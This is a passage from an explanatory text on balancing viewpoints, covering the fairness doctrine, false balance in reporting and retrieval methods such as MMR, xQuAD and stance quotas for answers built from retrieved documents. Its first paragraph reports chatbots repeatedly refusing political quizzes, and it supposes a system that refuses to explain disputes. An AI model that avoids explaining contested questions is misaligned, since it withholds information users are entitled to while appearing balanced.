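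In 1969 the Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine on the ground that the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of broadcasters, which means that fair coverage is owed to the audience. The commission later abandoned the doctrine, partly because it believed that stations were avoiding controversy to escape complaints. Any rule about shares has this weakness, since ignoring a dispute gives both sides equal coverage. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found similar avoidance when researchers gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, repeatedly refused to answer. Refusing to state a preference is different from refusing to explain a dispute, but a system that refused to explain disputes would pass every test of balance. The doctrine required stations to cover controversial issues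 in order to prevent this kind of silence.

Ballot papers come closest to the lotteries of fair ranking. Candidates can gain votes from being listed first, so some American states randomise or rotate the order. California draws a random alphabet for its elections and, for statewide offices, also rotates the names from district to district. No voter sees a balanced ballot, but each candidate gets a fairly equal chance at the top. This is enough for an election because officials add up all the votes, so an advantage in one district can offset a disadvantage in another, but readers' opinions about zoos are not added up in this way.

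Ballot order makes no exception for settled facts, so a candidate who believes the Earth is flat has the same chance of being listed first as anyone else. This equal treatment works only because other rules decide who may stand. Parties have a reason not to abuse those rules, since fielding two candidates for one seat would split their own vote, but there is no such penalty for splitting a viewpoint on a web page.

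### False balance

False balance makes two sides look more equal than the evidence warrants. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), it often comes from a respectable aim. Journalists learn to present both sides on matters of opinion, where no answer is objectively correct, and then do the same with facts that can be checked.

The classic evidence comes from climate reporting. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) analysed how four leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. About 53 per cent of the articles in the sample gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that its causes are purely natural. The paper concludes that the norm of balanced reporting made public discussion diverge from scientific discussion.

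They also found that 78 per cent of the articles gave balanced coverage to proposed measures, from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory. This figure is much weaker evidence of bias. *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that the press had a problem of false balance, but objects that the study confuses what the science says with what ought to be done. Scientists can establish that emissions warm the planet, but they have no special authority on how much the present generation should pay to reduce them, and several answers to that question may well deserve space.

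In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker found that coverage giving dissenters an equal voice with climate scientists lowered people's estimates of the scientific consensus, especially among supporters of free markets. The effect was neutralised when people were told beforehand how such coverage misleads. The paper puts actual agreement among publishing climate scientists at about 97 per cent, and the public's estimate at between 57 and 67 per cent. News coverage is only one possible cause of that gap, and Cook and his colleagues also blame lobbyists who pose as experts.

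The psychologist Derek Koehler examined a case closer to a well-informed AI answer. In experiments published in 2016, he told participants how many experts on a panel agreed or disagreed with claims about economics. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who did saw less difference than the others between the claims on which the experts largely agreed and those on which they were divided, even though they had the exact numbers in front of them. Giving the numbers helps, but an answer that gives two sides equal space and adds that 95 per cent of specialists favour one may still leave readers with the impression of an open dispute.

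Journalists still make this mistake. In September 2025 the American president warned of a link between autism and paracetamol use in pregnancy. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review of the evidence and its reporting, found that news coverage presented the president's warnings and the scientists' rebuttals as two equally valid sides.

Language models may resist false balance better than their tendency to agree with users would suggest. None of the three models in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) moved towards false balance when users expressed doubt about science, and one, Llama, asserted the consensus nearly three times as much as before. That is reassuring on settled questions, but the same response would be a fault on contested ones, where a user's doubts may be reasonable.

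### Mistaken experts and questions of value

The usual objection to allocating attention by expert support is that experts have been wrong. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and few believed the two Australian researchers who suspected a bacterium. The researchers were right and later won a Nobel Prize. A rule that split attention 95 to 5 would have given their view a sentence in a page-long answer, and a rule that required a minimum level of support might have left it out.

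Equal shares would avoid this problem but create another. Nobody knew in advance which minority would turn out to be right, so a rule that gave the ulcer researchers half the space would also have given half to many mistaken theories. A better remedy is to report how strong the evidence is as well as how many people accept it. Two experts with a decisive experiment may then deserve more room than fifty who repeat a textbook. But someone has to judge the experiment, and on most subjects that takes an expert.

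There is also no particular reason why attention should be proportional to support. Saito and Joachims made this point about relevance, and it applies equally to head counts. The space a view needs depends on how difficult it is to explain, not on how many people accept it. A view that 5 per cent of specialists hold might need a fifth of an answer to be intelligible, because readers haven't met it before. A refuted view might deserve one clause explaining why it failed.

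Expert agreement is a weaker guide to values than to facts. Specialists can estimate how many species captive breeding has saved and how confinement affects elephants. If 95 per cent of them also support zoos, that support depends partly on how they weigh the species saved against the effects on elephants, and their training does not make them better at this than anyone else. They may also share an interest in keeping zoos open, since zoos employ many of them. The 95 to 5 split and the 50 to 50 split in the example could both be accurate, since they measure different things.

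One solution is to allocate attention separately for the factual and moral parts of a question. An answer about zoos could follow specialist opinion on breeding and welfare and treat the main moral positions more evenly. There would then be no single target share for each side across the whole answer. If half the text covered facts at 95 to 5 and half covered values at 50 to 50, opponents of zoos would get 27.5 per cent, but that figure depends on how much of the answer concerns facts. It also assumes that the minority of specialists represents the opponents, who may accept every finding about captive breeding.

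### Decisions before the formula

All of these rules require first deciding whether the question is contested. Ofcom advises broadcasters that a majority view doesn't by itself end a controversy. It says an issue may be settled if science has established the answer and neither the established political parties nor significant scientific institutions appear to challenge it. Considering the parties' positions makes sense for a broadcasting regulator, but it would be risky as a general test, because politicians could reopen a scientific question simply by disputing it. The claims about paracetamol and autism, for example, came from a president. For factual questions, the state of the evidence is a better test, though it leaves borderline cases.

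The next decision is which viewpoints count and how finely to divide them. In the zoo example, requiring at least 10 per cent support among specialists would exclude the opponents, while requiring 3 per cent would include them. Every share in the table also depends on whether "keep only the zoos that breed endangered species" counts as support, opposition or a third position. No metric can detect a mistake in these choices, because it measures shares only among the viewpoints on its list.

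Who makes these decisions also matters. Wikipedia's editors argue about them in public. Ofcom acts under a statute and publishes its reasons, and GB News could challenge them in court, even if it lost. AI companies mostly decide for their own assistants. Brookings reports that no definition of neutrality is widely accepted across disciplines, and that its researchers know of no shared benchmark for political bias. OpenAI and Anthropic have developed their own tests, but outsiders can't tell exactly what these measure.

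Governments can also set the standard, though they may define neutrality to suit themselves. A recent American executive order on federal purchases of AI requires "ideological neutrality", but its definition of ideological bias includes disputed concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A user who believes that an assistant gave the opponents of zoos too little attention has no published ruling to challenge, and usually can't find out what share the company was aiming for.

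## Maximal marginal relevance and other diversity methods

After someone decides what share each viewpoint is due, a search engine still needs a procedure for picking and ordering the pages. Diversity methods do this by avoiding repetition, for the benefit of the reader rather than the pages. The standard method, maximal marginal relevance, compares pages with one another but does not account for which side they take. Later methods start from a list of aspects that the results should cover, and those aspects can be viewpoints.

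### Relevance minus repetition

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, introduced maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which builds a list one page at a time. It picks the most relevant page first. It then gives every remaining page the score

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar page already picked,

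adds the page with the highest score to the list, and recalculates the scores for the next place. A common measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 0 for texts with no words in common and 1 for texts that use the same words in the same proportions. Newer systems usually compute it from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

The setting λ (lambda) ranges from 1, where the penalty disappears and MMR ranks by relevance alone, to 0, where only difference from the earlier picks counts. Carbonell and Goldstein recommend starting at about 0.3 to survey a subject, then rewording the query and searching again at about 0.7. In their pilot study, four of five undergraduates chose MMR over plain relevance ranking for a search task, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

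The same paper also used MMR to summarize documents. The program split a document into sentences, selected some by MMR, and printed them in their original order. Three assessors judged the sentences of 50 articles, and the share of relevant sentences in the summaries did not differ significantly between λ = 1, 0.7 and 0.3. Carbonell and Goldstein found the clearest benefit in summaries of several documents, because news stories repeat much of the same background. MMR has therefore been used to produce text as well as lists from the beginning, although these summaries only copied existing sentences.

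### How MMR can pick one side twice

Suppose the first page MMR picks for "Should zoos exist?" defends zoos because captive breeding saves species. Two pages compete for second place. One defends zoos because of what children learn on school visits. The other opposes zoos and rebuts the breeding argument in much the same words. With λ at 0.5, the scores are:

| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to first page | Score |
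|---|---|---|---|
| supports zoos, new argument | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 |
| opposes zoos, rebuts the first page | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05 |

MMR picks the second supporting page over the rebuttal because the two are equally relevant and the supporting page is less similar to what has already been selected. This holds for every λ below 1. If the rebuttal had a relevance of 0.9, MMR would pick it only with λ above 0.8, where the penalty for repetition is weak.

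MMR does not inherently favor supporters. If the opposing page were about elephants in small enclosures, its similarity to the first page might be only 0.2, and its score of 0.30 would put it second. So MMR can balance a list when the two sides talk about different things, but it tends to fail when one side answers the other directly, which is probably the exchange an undecided reader most needs.

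An experiment on counterarguments is consistent with this. *Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) tested MMR on ArguAna, a collection in which each query is an argument and the system has to find the best counterargument. Success was measured with nDCG, which sums the relevance of the results, discounted logarithmically by rank, and divides by the best possible total. Ranking by similarity to the query scored 38.3 out of 100, and MMR with λ at 0.5 scored 0.2.

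Part of this collapse may come from how MMR calculates scores. If the collection also contains the query argument, MMR picks that text first. Every other text is then exactly as similar to the first pick as it is to the query, so at λ = 0.5 the relevance and redundancy terms cancel and every remaining text scores zero. But MMR also cut nDCG from 25.2 to 10.9 on Touché, another collection of arguments. Both results come from single runs, and nDCG measures relevance rather than balance.

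### Naming the aspects

Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, worked on ambiguous queries such as "Flash", which can mean a piece of software, a comic-book hero or a village in England. If 60 per cent of searchers want the software, a proportional rule would give it six of ten results. Agrawal and colleagues object that a searcher who has already seen the official software site hardly needs five more. Their method, intent-aware selection, instead maximises the chance that the average searcher finds at least one useful page:

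sum over categories c of P(c) × [1 − (1 − V₁)(1 − V₂)(1 − V₃)…]

P(c) is the share of searchers who mean category c, and each V is the chance that a given chosen page satisfies them. The product is therefore the chance that none of the chosen pages satisfies them.

The procedure starts by giving each category an unmet demand equal to P(c). It picks the page with the highest product of unmet demand and V, then multiplies that category's demand by 1 − V. For a page in several categories, it uses the sum of the products. The result is optimal if every page belongs to one category, and otherwise has at least 63 per cent of the best possible value.

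The categories could also be the two sides of the zoo question, with weights of 80 per cent for supporters (A) and 20 per cent for opponents (B). If every page has a 0.8 chance of satisfying people on its own side, the first supporting page reduces the supporters' unmet demand from 0.80 to 0.16. This is below the opponents' 0.20, so B comes next, and the first five places are A, B, A, B, A. With a chance of 0.4 the order is A, A, A, B, A, and with 0.2 all five places go to supporters. Supporters therefore get more places when their pages are less likely to satisfy people. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may leave some categories out.

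Replacing meanings with viewpoints also changes what the objective rewards. A searcher who wants the software doesn't need pages about the village, but a searcher who wants one viewpoint may still learn from the other. If P(c) is the share of searchers who want pages on a given side, the method counts them as served once they find a page they agree with, and gives no credit for that learning. Both sides appear only because the searcher's preference is unknown, so a personalised version could drop one of them. A designer who wants every reader to see both sides has to set the weights deliberately, which again raises the question of what each side deserves.

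xQuAD combines this approach with a separate score for relevance. Santos, Macdonald and Ounis (2010), in *Exploiting Query Reformulations for Web Search Result Diversification*, represent each aspect as a sub-query and took their sub-queries from the suggestions of three web search engines. The score of a page is

Each page's score is (1 − λ) × relevance to the query + λ × sum over sub-queries of (weight × relevance to the sub-query × chance that no earlier page satisfied it).

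Here λ is the weight on diversity, the reverse of its role in MMR. When λ is 1, the rule is the same as intent-aware selection, except that it uses sub-queries instead of categories.

xQuAD reverses the outcome of the MMR example. Let λ be 0.5, give the two viewpoints equal weights, and let each page have a relevance of 0.8 to its own viewpoint and none to the other. After the breeding page, the page about school visits scores 0.40 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.44. The rebuttal scores 0.40 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.8 × 1) = 0.60 and takes second place, whatever words it uses. However, a supporting page that merely repeated the breeding argument would also score 0.44. With only two aspects, xQuAD no longer distinguishes a new argument from an old one.

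One solution is to use two levels of aspects, with viewpoints at the first level and the reasons within them at the second. In their 2023 study of search results, Draws and colleagues compared four versions of xQuAD. Diversifying by three stances (against, neutral and in favour) or by reasons alone lowered the average bias score of the top ten from 0.47 to 0.42. Using seven stances lowered it to 0.39, and the two-level version did best, with the 0.35 reported earlier. Over all 50 results, the three-stance version slightly increased bias, from 0.33 to 0.35.

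### Scoring coverage with α-nDCG

Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008), in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, adapted nDCG to penalise repetition. They divide the information a searcher might want into "nuggets", such as single facts or answers. A page earns credit for each nugget it contains, and the credit shrinks every time an earlier page has already supplied that nugget:

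gain = sum over the page's nuggets of (1 − α)ʳ,

where r is the number of earlier pages with the same nugget. At α = 0 repetition costs nothing, and at α = 0.5 each repetition halves the credit. The gains then go through the logarithmic discount and the division by the best possible total, as in ordinary nDCG.

If the nuggets are the two viewpoints on zoos and α is 0.5, the pages in AAABBB have gains of 1, 0.5, 0.25, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the list scores 0.94. Strict alternation scores 1. Six supporting pages score 0.67 if three opposing pages were available. Unlike the difference metric, α-nDCG therefore scores a list lower when a side is missing. But it hardly penalises AAABBB, which the difference metric rates as the worst possible order.

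Using arguments as nuggets creates a different problem, because a ranking can earn more credit from a side with ten listed arguments than from a side with three. Clarke and colleagues mention a similar risk for obscure meanings of a query that have many nuggets. They also concede that repetition can be useful, since it may increase a reader's confidence in a claim. On a contested question, if three independent teams report that elephants die younger in zoos, the third report is a further reason to believe it, but it earns a quarter of the credit that the first does.

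### Places in proportion to support

Dang and Croft (2012), in *Diversity by Proportionality*, return to the proportional rule that Agrawal and colleagues rejected. They treat each place in the list as a seat in parliament and each aspect as a party, and fill the seats by the Sainte-Laguë method, which New Zealand uses in its elections. For every seat, each party's votes v are divided by 2s + 1, where s is the number of seats it already has, and the party with the largest quotient wins. With 80 per cent support for zoos, 20 per cent opposition and five places, the count goes as follows:

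| Place | Supporters' quotient | Opponents' quotient | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 / 1 = 80 | 20 / 1 = 20 | A |
| 2 | 80 / 3 = 26.7 | 20 / 1 = 20 | A |
| 3 | 80 / 5 = 16 | 20 / 1 = 20 | B |
| 4 | 80 / 5 = 16 | 20 / 3 = 6.7 | A |
| 5 | 80 / 7 = 11.4 | 20 / 3 = 6.7 | A |

The order is A, A, B, A, A. Placing the single opposing page third also gives the best score on the difference metric of the five possible positions. The page then gets 17 per cent of the exposure on the logarithmic curve, slightly less than its 20 per cent share of the positions.

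With two viewpoints and k places, a minority is guaranteed a place if its share exceeds 1/(2k), which is 10 per cent for five places and 5 per cent for ten. In the earlier example, the 95 to 5 split among specialists produces an exact tie for the tenth place.

Dang and Croft's simpler version, PM-1, assigns every page to one aspect and gives each seat to the best page for the winning aspect. PM-2 lets a page belong to several aspects. It scores each page by

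λ × (winning quotient × relevance to that aspect) + (1 − λ) × (the same product for every other aspect, added up),

and divides the seat among the aspects in proportion to the page's relevance to each. This gives a balanced overview a sensible role. Suppose the third place is open, λ is 0.5, one page has a relevance of 0.8 to the opposing side only, and an overview has 0.6 to both sides. The overview wins by 10.8 to 8.0 and uses half a place from each side's allotment.

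The same flexibility weakens the minority's guarantee, which holds strictly only when λ = 1. If the best opposing page had a relevance of only 0.5, it would score 5.0 and lose third place to a supporting page with a relevance of 0.8, which would score 6.4.

Dang and Croft tested their methods on 98 queries and about 50 million web pages. On the 2010 queries, with aspects supplied by human assessors, α-nDCG was 0.32 for the original ranking, 0.33 for MMR, 0.41 for xQuAD and 0.45 for PM-2. Naming the aspects helped. The experiments provide less evidence about unequal shares, because the test data didn't include each aspect's popularity and Dang and Croft weighted all aspects equally.

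PM-1 and PM-2 measure an aspect's popularity by the share of documents that cover it, which rewards flooding the collection with documents. The votes could equally come from a poll or a survey of specialists. A harder problem arises when the candidate set has no good page for one of the aspects, because both methods still give that aspect a seat and fill it with an irrelevant page. When the first search had found fewer than half of the aspects, they worsened the results for more queries than they improved.

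### Three tests for a minority view

The methods differ in whether they guarantee a minority view a place, whether they control its rank, and whether they need stance labels.

| Method | Guaranteed place | Control of rank | Stance labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR | no | no | not needed |
| Intent-aware selection | no | indirect, through weights and page quality | needed |
| xQuAD | no | indirect, through weights, λ and relevance | needed |
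| PM-1, or PM-2 with λ = 1 | yes, above 1/(2k) and if a suitable page exists | yes, for pages on one side | needed |
| PM-2 with λ below 1 | no | approximate | needed |

The labels can be probabilities, so a classifier can give a page a 70 per cent chance of opposing zoos instead of a definite label. With xQuAD, a designer could avoid a classifier by using "reasons to close zoos" as a sub-query and treating relevance to it as a sign of opposition. This is risky because some of the queries for opposing material in the 2023 study returned mostly supporting pages.

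MMR is the only method here that doesn't need a list of viewpoints, which makes it attractive for a system that has to handle new disputes every day. But without that list, it can't guarantee that any given viewpoint will be included.

### When a language model reads the list

Widely used software for retrieval-augmented generation, such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, includes MMR as an option. Brouillette and colleagues note that it is off by default and comes without guidance on when to turn it on. They tested it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two documents. Each method chose five passages from about 100, and a language model used those five to answer the question.

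| Selection | Needed documents found | Answers exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 78.7% | 50.8% |
| MMR, λ = 0.9 | 78.0% | 50.3% |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 72.8% | 47.6% |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | 58.6% | 41.6% |
| MMR, λ = 0.3 | 48.1% | 36.4% |

The setting that Carbonell and Goldstein recommended for surveying a subject did worst. A likely reason is that a person can skip an unhelpful page, but a language model may use it. Earlier studies cited by Brouillette and colleagues found that passages that relate to the question but don't contain the answer are especially harmful.

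Other work also favours relevance. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports that MMR consistently lowered nDCG in collections on specialised subjects. *Principled and Scalable Diversity-Aware Retrieval via Cardinality-Constrained Binary Quadratic Programming* (2026) varied the weight on relevance from 0.1 to 0.9 and concluded that systems of this kind typically need a weight of at least 0.5 to prevent made-up answers.

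The results reverse when the candidate set is full of near-copies. Brouillette and colleagues added copies of passages with their sentences shuffled. At the highest level of duplication, relevance ranking found only 52.7 per cent of the needed documents, while MMR found 74.9 per cent. MMR began to outperform relevance ranking when somewhere between 0.12 and 0.30 per cent of all pairs of passages were near-duplicates. The test was deliberately harsh, because half the copies came from the documents that held the answer. When the repetition came from overlapping passages instead, relevance ranking lost at most 4 points.

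Brouillette and colleagues therefore propose deciding for each query whether to apply MMR. Their rule calculates how many distinct documents the five most relevant passages effectively contain, from 1 if all are near-copies to 5 if they have nothing in common. It applies MMR only if this number is lower than the number of pieces of evidence the question needs. On HotpotQA, the rule stayed within 0.7 points of relevance ranking when there were few copies, and within 0.3 points of MMR when there were many.

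For a contested question, the required number would be at least the number of viewpoints. But the rule counts distinct texts, regardless of which side they take. Five supporting pages with five different arguments could easily count as more than two distinct documents, and the rule would leave that one-sided selection unchanged. The experiments also treat diversity only as a means to a correct answer. An answer about zoos is partly meant to present more than one view, so a loss on HotpotQA doesn't show that a more varied selection would make it worse.

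The kind of difference a method rewards also matters. *Considering Length Diversity in Retrieval-Augmented Summarization* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used MMR to choose example summaries for a language model that shortened sentences, and tuned λ on separate data. On one of its three collections, choosing the most similar examples scored 78.7 on a standard measure of overlap with the reference summaries, and ordinary MMR scored only 78.9. On another, both scored 80.1, while a version that varied the length of the examples scored 81.9. Length was the property that affected the output, and varying it directly worked better than varying the content. By the same logic, a system that needs both sides of a dispute should vary stance directly.

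Search engineers can also train a retrieval model to find documents that cover a question broadly, instead of correcting its results afterwards with λ. Ju, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Search for Coverage*, using an existing collection of broad questions that GPT-4 had split into sub-questions. They used another language model to judge which documents answered each sub-question, then trained the system to rank documents higher if they answered more of them. This raised coverage of relevant facts by 10 per cent over strong alternatives without reducing relevance. The sub-questions on petrol prices cover supply and demand, taxes and regulation, which are parts of an explanation rather than sides in a dispute. For zoos, the system would cover the opponents' case only if a sub-question were about it.

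## Choosing balanced sources before the answer is written

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) still relies on a candidate set and a ranked list, but the model usually receives only the first few documents, such as the top five or ten. A designer can choose these with any of the earlier methods, treating the model as the reader. For "Should zoos exist?", the designer could use MMR to avoid repetition or reserve places for each side. But most people read only the answer, so balanced sources help them only if the answer is balanced too.

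### A quota for each side

A stance quota reserves a fixed number of places for each viewpoint. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested one on 210 questions covering 42 disputed topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription. They made the document collection lopsided by adding accurate documents that all took the same side. In the most lopsided version, the added documents made up an average of 18.9 per cent of the debate documents on each topic.

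The search returns 50 documents ranked by relevance. A classifier labels the first 20 as supporting, opposing or neutral, and the system selects the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If it can't fill a category, it continues down the list to position 50. It then fills any empty places with the most relevant remaining documents, whatever their stance. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes three to five sentences using only the five selected documents. In some runs, the researchers also warned the model that the documents might be unbalanced and asked it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side evenly.

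A second model classed each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1). The average over all the questions is the stance score.

| Choice of five documents | Extra instruction | Score with supporting documents added | Score with opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant | no | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Most relevant | yes | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Quota | no | +0.153 | +0.038 |
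| Quota | yes | +0.024 | +0.019 |
| Random, from the first 20 | no | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| MMR, from the first 20 | no | +0.197 | −0.148 |

With extra supporting material, the quota alone removed 59 per cent of the lean, the instruction alone removed 31 per cent, and the two together removed 94 per cent. With extra opposing material, the instruction alone removed only 10 per cent, probably because it can't supply arguments missing from the documents. Four other models gave similar results. With the quota and the instruction together, all their scores were within 0.063 of zero.

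A stance score of zero has the same weakness as equal average exposure. It could mean that every answer was balanced, or that half the answers supported one side and half the other. Yang and colleagues also had a language model rate how well each answer covered the relevant arguments. In this test, which used the collection without the one-sided additions, the quota and instruction together raised the average rating from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5. Two human raters also found an improvement in a sample of about 50 pairs of answers. These ratings are better evidence than the stance score that readers would get both sides, but they don't show how much of the gain came from the quota.

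### Different texts or different sides

MMR left a clearly larger lean than the quota did when the extra material was opposing. When the extra material was supporting, the difference between the two could be due to chance. Choosing sources at random did little better than choosing them by relevance alone.

MMR selected fewer of the added documents than the quota did, 0.90 per question compared with 0.99 when the additions were opposing. Its answers still leaned further, because the collection already contained opposing documents and MMR doesn't limit how many it picks in total. This fits the earlier zoo example, in which MMR picked a second supporting argument over a rebuttal. The comparison slightly favours the quota, which could search down to position 50 while MMR could choose only from the first 20.

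The quota stops a side from gaining places by publishing more, but publishing many documents can still determine which sources represent that side. When the added documents were on the supporting side, they filled an average of 1.18 of the five places under the quota. A zoo association that published hundreds of pages could easily take both supporting places from independent conservationists.

### Mislabelled documents

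A quota balances documents by their assigned labels, which can be wrong. The classifier had a macro F1 of 0.89 on topics absent from its training data, and most of its errors confused supporting with opposing documents. As a result, the final five documents included at least one mislabelled document for 30 per cent of the questions when supporting documents were added, and for 23 per cent when opposing documents were added.

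These errors mostly made no detectable difference to the stance score. However, when the quota was used without the instruction and the additions were opposing, answers based on mislabelled documents leaned further towards the added material. The groups with errors contained only 49 to 64 questions, so the experiment could have missed smaller effects.

A quota can fail badly when the classifier mislabels documents. In one case, the question was whether people prefer digital voting methods, and two documents defended voting machines by attacking online voting. The classifier labelled both as opposing, apparently because of their negative tone. The model therefore received four supporting documents, one neutral and none opposing, although seven of the first 20 results were opposing. A classifier could make the same mistake with a page that defends zoos by condemning private menageries.

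### Learning which document adds a viewpoint

A quota of two supporting and two opposing documents is also designed for questions with two sides, so it doesn't fit the earlier question of what a city should do with its old zoo. In *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG*, Duan, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead train a program to predict how many new viewpoints each document would add to those already selected.

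Suppose the selection contains one page proposing to close all zoos. A second page with the same proposal adds no new viewpoint, while a page that discusses both keeping only the breeding zoos and leaving things as they are adds two. The program trains on pairs of candidates for the same partial selection, each labeled to show which candidate adds more. It learns how to weigh 18 features, such as a document's relevance, its length and its similarity to the documents already chosen. It can then handle new questions without viewpoint labels. For each question, it keeps adding the highest-scoring document that fits until it reaches a fixed limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 750 words.

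Duan and colleagues measured the share of known viewpoints that at least one selected document supported. The average across four collections was 96 per cent for their learned method, 92 per cent for MMR, 91 per cent for random choice and 86 per cent for ranking by relevance alone. In one case about corruption, from an international survey, MMR left out the view of people who saw no corruption, while their method covered all four viewpoints.

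The advantage over MMR is uncertain. On each of the four collections, the difference in coverage could be due to chance, and two of the collections had only six test questions each. With a different embedding model, the method did worse than MMR on one collection. It also relies on the same kind of text similarity as MMR, so it may still overlook a rebuttal that uses the same words as the argument it answers. Duan and colleagues didn't test whether the extra viewpoints reached a written answer.

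### Fair ranking with a model as the reader

Fair-ranking methods rely on an estimate of how much attention each position gets, and a model may not read a list as people do. *Towards Fair RAG* (Kim and Diaz, 2024) assumes that a model gives equal attention to every document it receives and none to the rest, so each position has a weight of 1 down to the cut-off and 0 below it.

Suppose a system passes the model only the first four of the six zoo pages. The order AAABBB gives the model three supporting pages and one opposing page, while ABABAB gives it two of each. ABBABA counts as equally balanced, since the order within the first four makes no difference. The cut-off makes an unbalanced ranking more harmful, because a page just below it gets no attention, whereas a human reader might have scrolled down.

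Kim and Diaz drew rankings at random, as in the expected-exposure method described earlier, and varied how evenly the draws spread exposure among useful documents. They tested twelve combinations of search method and language model on seven tasks in which the model personalises text using a person's past documents. Moderate randomness often left output quality unchanged or slightly improved it, while nearly complete randomness usually lowered it.

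Kim and Diaz also estimated which documents the model had used. Spreading exposure more evenly generally made the model use its sources more evenly too. Exposure and use did not match exactly, partly because models concentrated on a few documents when the others were of little use. As with ranked lists, the guarantee holds only on average over many draws, whereas a quota applies to every answer.

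In *Towards FairRAG*, Tikoo (2026) tested how closely the gender balance of a model's answers follows that of the sources it retrieves. In a small experiment, GPT-4o mini named leading figures in various fields, using five short biographies for each answer. The biographies came from a collection with equal numbers of women and men.

| Ranking method | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of citations | Names correctly cited |
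|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Random draw favouring relevance | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| About half the places for women | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Random draw steered towards equal exposure | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

The model cited women more when retrieval gave them more exposure, but nearly equal exposure led to more citations of women than men. The most balanced method also produced the fewest correctly cited names, which Tikoo attributes to it promoting less relevant documents. Naming people from a set of biographies is close to copying the list, so balance probably carries over from retrieval to the answer more directly here than it would in an argument about zoos.

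In *Who Benefits from RAG?*, Dehghan and McDonald (2026) extended Kim and Diaz's work to groups of topics defined by characteristics such as popularity or age. Their systems wrote Wikipedia articles and titles. Retrieval improved overall accuracy but widened the differences between groups. A group's exposure could correlate strongly with the accuracy of answers about it, either positively or negatively, so giving a group more documents doesn't reliably improve those answers. None of these three studies measured viewpoints.

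### How strongly models follow their sources

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025, *MILLSTONE*) measured how arguments change the side a model takes. They collected arguments on 107 disputed American issues from Britannica's ProCon website and required models to choose between two positions. The models saw no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both sides. They randomised the order of the arguments. The researchers tested five models on all the issues and four more on the ten issues that had divided the first five most.

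Most models moved towards the side with more arguments, but the size of the shift varied widely. Without any arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time it saw only arguments in favour, and opposed it 97 per cent of the time when it saw only arguments against. When the arguments were split three to one, it supported removal 93 per cent of the time if most were in favour, but opposed it only 59 per cent of the time if most were against.

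A single contrary argument can greatly change a model's answers. Llama 3.1 405B's answers about the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, were always negative when the model was given only arguments against the law. Adding one argument in favour reduced the share of negative answers to 6.7 per cent. For eight of the nine models, a single contrary argument moved answers by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue. On other issues, one-sided arguments made no difference or moved answers in the opposite direction.

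These shifts started from strong positions. In 39 per cent of the combinations of model and issue, the model chose the same side at least 95 per cent of the time before it saw any arguments. All five models tested on the full set also chose the supporting side on most issues. A similar tendency might explain why the quota alone left a score of +0.153 in Yang and colleagues' experiment, though they didn't establish the cause.

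Equal numbers of documents therefore don't guarantee an even answer, and a four-to-one selection doesn't necessarily produce an 80 to 20 split. Triedman and Shmatikov used models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. Forcing a model to choose a side also exaggerates small preferences. A model that barely favours zoos would give the same answer as one that strongly favours them, even if their written explanations would give each side quite different shares of the space.

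Repetition also influences models. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models up to ten documents that contradicted their initial answers to yes-or-no questions. Paraphrases of one document reversed 70 to 77 per cent of the answers, while separate documents reversed 63 to 68 per cent. When separate documents did reverse an answer, however, it took fewer of them on average. A quota doesn't prevent such repetition, since both supporting places can go to versions of the same argument. Applying MMR within each side would reduce that risk without changing the balance between the sides.

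### Position weights for a model

Most experiments on document order contradict Kim and Diaz's assumption of equal attention. In *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), six models read one correct and one incorrect document about a biomedical question. All six were more accurate when the correct document came first, by between 2 and 19 percentage points, although the smallest difference could be due to chance. *Lost at the End* (2026) also reports a strong advantage for the first position, and a second useful passage helped little if it came later. Naphade likewise found that earlier documents had more influence.

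Other results point the other way or show almost no effect. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026), models relied more on whichever statement came immediately before the question. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) reports that swapping two conflicting documents barely changed how often a model followed the second one, from 50 to 52 per cent. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), the first documents had the most influence when all the documents were in order of relevance, but not when the researchers shuffled them. The prompts were short, and results may differ for longer ones.

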